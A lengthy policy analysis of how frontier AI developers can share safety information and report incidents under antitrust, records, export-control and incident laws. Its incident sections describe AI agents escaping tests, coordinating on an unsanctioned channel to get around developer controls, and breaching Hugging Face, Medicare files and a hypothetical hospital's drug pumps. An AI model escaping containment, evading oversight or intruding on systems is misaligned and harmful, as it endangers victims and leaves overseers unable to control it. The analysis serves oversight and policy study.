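In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down together and wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies behind them for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs rely largely on public replies to Amodei's essay by the companies' executives. This evidence looks thin, because executives can publicly agree that slowing down would be wise without agreeing to do it. But the companies still have to pay to defend the case.

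Trump administration officials gave Amodei little encouragement. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more open. He said on September 17 that the administration was considering whether to extend its antitrust guidance on cybersecurity to AI threats. He added that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", but that none had asked for one (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*). That had changed by October 7, when Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies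 had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

The department does not seem to have updated the guidance. On December 3 it published a memo on companies' use of AI, which Smalley (2026) covers in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. The memo deals with internal controls and criminal misconduct, so it probably does not settle what competitors may tell each other. The Biden administration also withdrew the more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

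OpenAI does not think it needs an antitrust waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said in an interview that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Miller similarly finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint work than the debate suggests.

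These views are compatible with Amodei's, because agreeing to slow down differs from sharing warnings. Developers can exchange jailbreaks and attack data today with little antitrust risk. To agree on how fast to train or release models, they probably need an Act of Congress, since neither the Justice Department nor the FTC can stop private lawsuits.

Most antitrust specialists who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, opposed an exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted guidance. The sample is small, as the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes only seven replies. One respondent asked for "prompt (!)" answers to companies that request review letters. Another argued that agencies can correct outdated guidance more easily than Congress can correct a statute.

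Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that lawmakers have added it to an annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would help with warnings about dangerous capabilities, where the 2014 statement is weakest, but would not cover a joint slowdown.

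### Public-records requests

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, including information that companies have shared with CAISI. FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone else. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether the promise is essential, so companies have reason to get one in writing.

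Test results that CAISI produces itself are a harder case, because the agency did not obtain them from the company. It could argue that releasing a score would reveal confidential facts about the model, or rely on another exemption, such as the one for classified information. A developer's access agreement should therefore specify how CAISI will treat its own findings as well as the documents it receives.

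The company should also mark the confidential passages in everything it sends. Agencies generally have to notify a company before releasing material it has marked, and the company can object or sue. The company can instead show officials a document on its own computers without giving them a copy, though they may then have no record to consult in an emergency. Neither method keeps information from Congress, because agencies cannot use FOIA's exemptions to refuse a congressional request.

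In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers UK AISI because it is part of a government department. The Act exempts information that officials received in confidence. It also exempts information whose release would harm commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

California's SB 53 gives firmer protection to the filings it requires. It exempts critical safety incident reports, and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, from the state's Public Records Act. The exemption does not clearly cover an ordinary email in which a company volunteers a worrying result. State officials may also send incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. FOIA would then apply to the federal copy.

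Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78 also lets them exchange confidential information, which could include a developer's Model Report, with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Members of the public can request documents from the Commission, which can refuse in order to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

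### Liability and the 2015 cybersecurity law

A warning can become evidence against the company that gave it. If a developer tells CAISI that its model could help someone make a pathogen, and a victim later sues, the victim's lawyers may demand the message to show that the company knew about the risk. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear legal liability or penalties.

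The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this fear for ordinary cyber threats. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures if they follow its rules, such as removing irrelevant personal information. It exempts what they share with the government from FOIA and largely prevents regulators from using it in enforcement. It also contains an antitrust exemption for cyber threats, which is a narrow version of the waiver that Amodei wants and does not allow companies to fix prices or exchange their future competitive plans.

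A company that shares indicators with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be protected from lawsuits. A company that emails an indicator to CAISI instead may not be protected.

The law's main weakness for AI developers is that it defines a threat in terms of the security of computer systems and the data on them. Courts do not seem to have applied it to AI models, so the answers below are judgements.

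| Information | Does the 2015 law cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses from an attempt to steal model weights | Yes | They identify an attack on a computer system |
| A hidden instruction on a web page that makes an AI agent send a user's files to an attacker | Very probably | The attacker gets around a security control and takes data |
| A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen | Doubtful | The user misuses the model but may not compromise any system or data |
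| Account patterns that suggest adversarial distillation | Doubtful | The law excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, though hacked accounts could change the answer |
| A score showing that a model is good at biology | Almost certainly not | It describes an ability, not an attack on a system |

The law has also become unreliable. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November and has since extended it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* gives the latest expiry date as December 11, 2026. The House has passed a defence bill whose Section 1706 would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected. Before sharing information after December 11, a company should check whether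 Congress has extended the law again.

Section 1706 would add a definition of AI and deal with AI that companies use for cybersecurity. As MeriTalk describes it, the section would not clearly protect findings about a model's dangerous capabilities.

For information outside the 2015 law, a company can ask an institute to promise to use the information only for evaluation. Such a promise is useful, but one from CAISI would not bind a court or the FTC. The EU's AI Act offers no comparable protection, because Article 78 restricts disclosure but does not stop the AI Office from using a company's information to enforce the Act. Companies should also keep their messages factual and avoid guessing at legal fault before investigating.

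### Export controls and classified findings

American export rules can apply even when information stays in the country. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague who is not a permanent resident, the rules usually treat this as an export to the colleague's country. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so another FMF member may need a licence to send a controlled document there.

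Export controls probably don't apply to most jailbreaks and test scores. But a file that includes the model's answers could contain controlled details, such as how to produce certain pathogens. The safest approach is to send the prompt and describe the answer in general terms. The controls on hacking tools exempt information that companies share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, which helps them share many security warnings.

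Export controls on the models themselves can change within weeks. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department rescinded them at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A company should therefore check the rules on the day it gives a foreign institute access, even if it did so for the same institute a month earlier.

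The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A company's own biology result therefore does not become classified just because it is alarming, but CAISI's result from a test with secret questions may be classified. If it is, only company employees with a security clearance and a need to know can receive it, and they cannot pass it on through the FMF. The company should ask for an unclassified summary that its engineers can use.

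Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists. The Energy Department holds that this can include information produced without government involvement. If a model writes what looks like a working design, the developer should stop copying the answer and contact the department before sending it to anyone else.

### An invented example

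A company's internal memo about an unreleased model reports a jailbreak that also works on competitors' public models, a score of 71% on a private biology test and a planned release date of March 1, 2027. The memo contains nothing classified or export-controlled.

| Item | Competitor | Testing institute | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak report | Yes, through the FMF | Yes | The competitor can fix its own model and learns little about the company's plans |
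| Capability score | No; at most a general warning that a lawyer has approved | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement | The exact score shows how strong the next product is, but the institute needs it to check the company's conclusion |
| Release date | No | Yes, under the same agreement | The competitor could time its own launch around it, but the institute has to schedule its tests |

The company should send the memo to neither recipient, because it mixes all three items. It should write a separate jailbreak report without customers' names or the model's dangerous answers. It should also leave the launch price out of anything it sends to the institute, which doesn't need the price for testing.

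The company may want its competitors to fix the jailbreak before it publishes the details. It can tell them when it will publish, but should not link that date to its launch. It can also delay its own launch if it thinks the model is unsafe. It should not offer to delay on the condition that a competitor delays too, since that would turn a safety warning into a negotiation about release dates.

### How much protection should companies get?

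In June 2026 the FMF's director, Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies. He thought guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

A company with a large legal department can answer most of these legal questions, at some cost, but a start-up that finds a serious jailbreak might keep quiet about it. Guidance on common cases would help both, and officials could write it without weakening the law.

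Broader protection is harder to justify. One of the Chamber's respondents warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. AI Central similarly points out that a developer that helps set a shared capability threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

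Protection from liability and public-records requests could also help companies hide flaws. A company that knew about a dangerous flaw might report it to an agency and then argue that nobody could use the information in court. Congress could prevent this by protecting the report but not the facts in it. A plaintiff could not use the company's report to CAISI, but could still obtain the original test results from the company's files.

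An antitrust exemption could follow the same approach. It could list the technical information that companies may exchange, exclude prices, release dates and the pace of development, and require them to keep a log that the Justice Department can inspect. An expiry date several years away would make Congress review the exemption without the repeated deadlines that have made the 2015 law unreliable.

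## Reporting an incident to the authorities in time

A company can usually choose whether to share a jailbreak or a test score, but it must report an event its model causes if the event meets a legal definition, sometimes within a day. California's SB 53 has required such reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from January 1, 2027. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories.

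### Definitions and deadlines

| Rule | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
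| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General |
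| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company learns that its model was involved | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days, counted the same way | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days, counted the same way | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, counted the same way | Same |

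The California deadlines come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York deadlines are in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's text of this year's amendment to the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27 has the 72-hour deadline. The EU deadlines are in Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

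California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words. Any of four events counts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

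Only the last of these can occur without any harm. If a thief copied a company's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it in either state. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it damages property, so the narrower wording for reports may have been deliberate.

The second event is ambiguous because the law defines a catastrophic risk by its scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The most natural reading is that a company must report a harm only if it reaches that scale. But one could argue that a smaller harm counts if it came from a danger that might have killed more than 50 people. A careful company would adopt the second reading, since an unnecessary report has little downside.

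Illinois has followed the same model. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law's definitions closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The deadlines in the table come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The 24-hour deadline presumably applies to imminent danger to life, as it does elsewhere. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some provisions, including those on audits, take effect at a different time (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

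The EU Code covers more kinds of event. Its five-day category includes cyberattacks and the copying of model weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself, even if nobody is hurt. A developer whose weights are stolen could therefore have to report the theft to the EU within five days but not have to report it to California.

### What starts the clock

These deadlines all start when the company knows enough about the event, not when the event happens, and the rules differ on how much it has to know.

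SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers the incident, but the law does not define discovery. Suppose engineers notice strange network traffic from an agent on May 3, 2027, and an investigation confirms on May 20 that the agent caused an injury. The company could argue that it discovered the incident on May 20 and has until June 4 to report it. In New York, the 72 hours would start as soon as the company had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, which might be only a few days after May 3.

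New York Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, with reports required only when an incident had definitely taken place. City & State New York (2025) reports that the version she signed in December 2025 included two changes won by legislative leaders: a shorter deadline and a requirement to report once there is reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

Under the EU Code, the reporting period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The company does not need proof that the model caused the harm, because the Code also requires a report if the company suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". A company that is unsure whether its suspicion is strong enough should count from the day it first suspected the model.

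A company that never looks for incidents could, in principle, never trigger the reporting deadline. The Code therefore requires signatories to search for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the businesses that build on their models how to report problems. California's requirements are lighter. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and members of the public can report incidents directly to the Office of Emergency Services.

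### What to put in the first report, and how to complete it

California and New York ask for the same four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A company could fit all of this on one page. It doesn't have to explain why the model behaved as it did. If it learns more later, it "may" file an amended report, though neither state requires it to. But both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that discovers its first report was badly wrong would therefore be unwise to leave it uncorrected.

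The EU Code asks for more. The first report has to cover seven points, to the best of the company's knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available material showing how the model was involved
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

If the company does not yet know one of these things, it records the gap in the report. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The final report adds a root-cause analysis and any related patterns the company has noticed since the model's release, such as a series of near-misses. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and has assessed and reduced the risks behind it. The company largely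 decides when it has done this, so it can delay the final report by keeping the incident open, but it must then keep sending the regular updates.

Companies may worry that a report will look like a confession. The Code's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but SB 53 has no such statement.

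### Penalties for late or missing reports

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation also applies to a large developer that fails to report an incident. New York allows the same amount for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims cannot sue for the California penalty, and New York's law gives them no right to sue over a violation.

Both penalty provisions mention only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but these provisions do not let the state fine it for failing to do so.

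The EU Code has no penalties of its own, but a signatory that missed the Code's deadlines would struggle to show that it had reported "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires, and the Commission can fine it for breaking the Act. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the maximum EU fine of 3% is $300 million. A $1 million penalty in California is only 0.01% of turnover, so the company would probably report there more to protect its reputation than to avoid the fine.

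California and New York may eventually accept a federal incident report in place of a state one. Each can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer would then declare that it intends to follow the federal standard, and breaking that standard would violate state law. New York would still require a copy of each report when the developer sends it to the federal authorities, but California would not.

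### An invented incident

A hypothetical company has signed the Code and sells a model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. On Saturday, February 27, 2027, an agent running on that model escapes from an internal test and breaks into a Belgian hospital's network. It disables a system that controls drug pumps, and two patients receive the wrong dose and fall seriously ill. At 09:00 on Monday, March 1, the company's security staff find the agent's logs and realise what has happened. The pumps are still unsafe, and nobody knows whether the hospital can recover its systems.

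The company has lost control of a frontier model, causing bodily injury, so the event is a critical safety incident in all three states. It also falls into several of the EU categories.

| Due | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 09:00 | Warning of imminent danger, under the California and New York 24-hour rules | An authority that can act, probably the Belgian police or emergency services |
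| Tuesday, March 2, 09:00 | Illinois report, if its 24-hour rule applies | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Wednesday, March 3 | First EU report, under the two-day rule | AI Office and the Belgian authority |
| Thursday, March 4, 09:00 | New York report, under the 72-hour rule | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Tuesday, March 16 | California report, under the 15-day rule | Office of Emergency Services |
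| Wednesday, March 31 | First EU update, if the company filed its first report on March 3 | AI Office and the Belgian authority |
| Friday, June 11 | Final EU report, if the company resolves the incident on April 12 | AI Office and the Belgian authority |

The two-day rule applies only to irreversible disruption. The company should assume the disruption is irreversible until the hospital knows more, because finding out could take longer than two days. If it were clear that the hospital could restore its systems, the break-in would still be a serious cybersecurity breach, and the report would be due on Saturday, March 6. The Code does not mention weekends, so the safe course is to file by Friday.

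The deadline would be March 11 if death were the only harm, and March 16 if serious injury were the only harm. In this case, a single report on March 3 meets all the EU deadlines. But if one of the patients died on March 8, the company should tell the AI Office by March 11 instead of waiting for its next update, because the ten days run from when the company learned that its model was involved, not from the death.

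It is unclear whether the 24-hour warning replaces the 15-day report in California, since the law makes the longer deadline "subject to" the shorter one. The two can go to different recipients, so the company should send both. It has no good reason to wait until March 16, because California requires the same four items as New York and the company can send the same text to both offices on March 4.

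In that text, the company might give the date as February 27 and explain that it lost control of a frontier model, which injured two people. It would briefly describe the escape and the damage to the pumps, state that the incident arose from internal use, and add that it doesn't yet know how the agent got out.

None of these rules requires the company to tell the hospital, but it should do so first, on Monday morning, because the hospital's staff can disconnect the pumps.

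### Four sets of incidents from 2026

The real incidents of 2026 were less clear-cut, mainly because nobody is publicly known to have been hurt. New York's and Illinois's rules were not yet in force, so only SB 53 and the EU Code could have applied.

| Incident | When it happened | Known notice or disclosure | SB 53 definition | EU Code category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | OpenAI's technical report in August | Arguable, under the deception clause | Cybersecurity breach, if the rules cover internal tests |
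| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files in Australia | June 18 | Notice to the Australian government on September 10 | Probably not met | Cybersecurity breach, but with a victim outside the EU |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Public disclosure on July 30 | Probably not met | Cybersecurity breach, if the rules cover internal tests |
| Breaches that Google confirmed | May | Public confirmation in September | Probably not met, unless someone was hurt | Probably a cybersecurity breach |

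Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If July 20 was the day of discovery, a report to California would have been due by August 4, and a five-day report under the EU Code by July 25. If New York's law had applied, it would have required a report by July 23.

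Whether OpenAI had to report the attack to California depends on the deception clause. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer probably does not apply, because the agents were taking part in a hacking evaluation. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not sanctioned. This suggests that they got around OpenAI's controls, but doing so is not always deception. The episode must also have demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. A coordinated attack by hundreds of agents on a real company seems good evidence of that, and reporting it was the safer choice.

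Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI did, because California keeps these reports confidential. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the first anonymised summary to be sent to the state legislature by January 1, 2027. The European Commission sent OpenAI questions about its incidents in October. Either the Commission had received no report by then, or it wanted to know more than the report contained.

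The clearest case of slow reporting involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent opened Medicare files on June 18. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the agent opened the files (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026; The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

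Those 84 days include two delays. OpenAI learned of the breach on August 1 at the earliest, so it did not know about it for at least the first 44 days. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Even a 10-day delay would have missed both a 72-hour deadline and the EU Code's five-day deadline. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the breach on or after August 26.

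SB 53 probably did not apply to the Medicare breach. Unauthorized access to private health files can harm people, but it causes no bodily injury, and the damage would have to exceed $1 billion to count as a catastrophe. The EU Code's cybersecurity category fits better. But even if that category covered a victim in Australia, the report would have gone to the AI Office, which could do little for Australian patients.

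On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one at least three months later. If the configuration let the models reach real systems by mistake, they may not have needed to deceive anyone, in which case SB 53's deception clause would not apply. Under the EU Code, Anthropic would have had five days to report after learning that its models were involved. The public disclosure date does not show whether it met that deadline.

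Google's timetable was similar. In September it confirmed breaches that had taken place in May, so the public learned of them at least three months after they happened. As with Anthropic, the date of a public statement does not reliably show when the victims or an authority first heard, because the company may have told them privately much earlier.

### Why a serious event can fall outside every definition

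The state laws focus on catastrophes. SB 53 was written to alert officials to "serious risks and harms from the very most advanced" systems, and its definition centers on deaths, injuries and very large losses. An agent that breaks into a company and copies its customers' data can cause expensive damage without coming close to any of those. The law counts intangible property such as data towards its $1 billion loss threshold, but not a drop in the victim's share price.

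The deception clause was meant to catch warning signs before anyone got hurt, but it covers only deception of the developer's own controls. It may apply if a model lies to its developer's monitors, but not if the model lies to a hospital's security system while the developer is watching.

The EU Code fills much of this gap by listing cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act itself may not cover them. The Act's definition of a serious incident, as enacted in 2024, covers death and serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cyberattacks. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in any conflict, so a company could argue that a break-in without one of these harms was not a serious incident. This argument seems weak for a signatory,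 which has agreed to a text that names cyberattacks as an example, but it may work better for a company that never signed. A developer could also raise the unresolved question of whether the Act covers models in internal tests.

Data breach laws don't solve the problem either, because they usually place the main duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. In the Medicare case, that was the Australian government. It could not report the breach because it did not know about it, while the company whose agent got in had the logs.

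The October guidance on control incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA fits these events much better, because it applies whether or not an incident causes harm. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify. But the guidance came out after all four sets of incidents, and a company can ignore it without penalty.

### Are the deadlines too short?

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that definitions of a reportable incident should be specific enough for companies to apply consistently and refer to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. If a definition is vague, each company interprets it differently, so officials cannot compare the reports and people lose confidence in the data. The Forum is also concerned that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company already knows the root cause.

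The criticism of vague definitions applies to the state laws, which do not define "loss of control" or explain how a company should judge whether a catastrophic risk has materially increased. Two developers with identical incidents could reach opposite conclusions in good faith. But this vagueness is at least as likely to produce too few reports as too many, because a company that is unsure can choose the reading that does not require a report. The state definitions are also not too broad, since they probably miss most of the incidents described above.

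The criticism of deadlines is less convincing for these laws, because California and New York never require a root cause and the EU Code requires one only in the final report. The FMF has a better case against the Code's two-day rule, because a company has to describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events while its engineers may still be trying to stop the agent. Even then, the company can report what it knows and list the details it hasn't yet established.

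Short deadlines do burden companies. In the invented example, the company has to report to authorities in at least four jurisdictions in just over three days, while the people who best understand the incident are busy containing it. A reasonable-belief trigger will also produce some false alarms. Most of this burden comes from sending separate forms to several recipients, so the states could reduce it by accepting one common notice, without extending any deadline.

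Late notice increases the harm to victims, because an organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot change its passwords, check which files the intruder opened or warn the people whose records were in them. OpenAI gave notice on September 10, at least ten days after discovering the intrusion, and the Australian government could have used that time to take these steps. Authorities also lose time to act. If several developers have the same flaw in their test environments, an official who hears about the first escape within three days may be able to warn the others before the next one.

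A narrow rule could meet the FMF's demand for precision and still protect victims. Legislators could require a developer to notify both the victim and the authority within 72 hours of reasonably believing that its model had entered another organisation's systems without permission, even if nobody was hurt. The notice would contain only the basic facts, with the analysis due later. Engineers can usually establish whether a model entered someone else's system, which is much easier than judging whether catastrophic risk has increased. The rule would probably have covered all four sets of incidents, and it would exclude the failed attempts and minor anomalies that the FMF fears would overwhelm officials.

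Such a rule would not address the weeks in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done in Australia. To shorten that delay, developers would have to review their agents' logs much sooner after each test, and legislators could require them to do so within a fixed number of days.

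## Checking from outside whether the sharing happens

A 72-hour deadline does little good if nobody can find out that a company missed it. Outsiders usually have to rely on indirect evidence, because California keeps incident reports confidential, companies send voluntary notices in private, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does not publish its members' messages.

### What outsiders can see in each channel

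Sharing is easiest to check when it leads to a published evaluation. When the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they published the results. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that jailbreaks got the model to give "answers that should have been prevented". Readers had proof from outside Anthropic that the company had provided the model, but they could not tell when Anthropic received the results or what the institutes left out.

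The public can see only some legal filings. SB 53 exempts companies' reports and risk summaries, as well as employees' reports, from public-records requests, according to its text on Counsel Stack. Companies' safety frameworks and transparency reports are public. From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement in Illinois, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. A company missing from the list is either late or believes that the law does not cover it.

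| Channel | What an outsider can confirm | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation | The institute had access, what it tested and when it published | The institute tested a company's earlier models but publishes nothing on the latest one |
| Statutory filing | The public documents exist and are up to date | A victim or journalist reveals an incident first; the authority then asks the company basic questions |
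| Private notice | Usually nothing, unless the sender or recipient confirms it | The company mentions "discussions" with officials but gives no date; a promise to notify disappears from its policy |
| Message between companies | The FMF's general statement that members have shared information | A jailbreak that one member has fixed still works on another member's model weeks later |

Anyone with access to the public models can look for the last of these signs, but it is not conclusive, because the second company may have received the warning and found the problem hard to fix.

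Outsiders can rarely tell from public dates whether a notice was late, as the incidents of 2026 showed. It is even harder to tell whether a notice lacked detail. Follow-up questions from a regulator are weak evidence that it did, because regulators also ask questions about thorough reports.

A change in a company's policy is sometimes the only public sign that notices may stop. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define its ASL-4 protections by the time it reached ASL-3. The company's main version history did not mention the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. A reviewer should save a dated copy of every policy and compare the full texts instead of relying on the company's list of changes.

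### Two studies that scored the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched documents the companies had released by December 31, 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with scores ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

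Four of the indicators concern information sharing:

- All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.
- Nine (56.3%) had published evidence of sharing information with other companies.
- Seven (43.8%) belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, in most cases the FMF.
- Two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, had published evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

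The study measures public evidence of sharing, so the last figure does not mean that only two companies ever told officials anything. For sharing with governments, the study mostly measures whether an agreement existed. OpenAI and Anthropic scored because they had signed agreements letting the US institute test their models, but a company that privately briefed officials every week would have scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish information.

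The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, organised it under 37 indicators and sent it to seven outside experts. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. The experts graded the companies in areas they knew well, and the institute averaged their grades.

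In the information-sharing category, Anthropic got a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. The next highest grade was Meta's D+. But only one of the category's ten indicators covers incident reports and notices to governments. Others include whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, has signed the EU Code or answered the institute's own survey. Experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so a B+ does not show that a company is good at notifying governments.

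The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades themselves. OpenAI said in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. It presumably meant its own policies, since California law already required it to report critical safety incidents. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework still included the company's promise to "aim to" tell authorities about unmitigated dangers. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how an "AI Incident Commander" assembles a response team and how the company reports to authorities by the legal deadlines.

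The evidence also has gaps. Anthropic's entry on government notices does not mention that four months earlier the company had deleted its promise to notify the US government. The institute found no commitment by xAI to notify governments, although xAI's August 2025 framework promised to alert law enforcement to imminent threats. Reviewers did notice that four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause development, which was the main point of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

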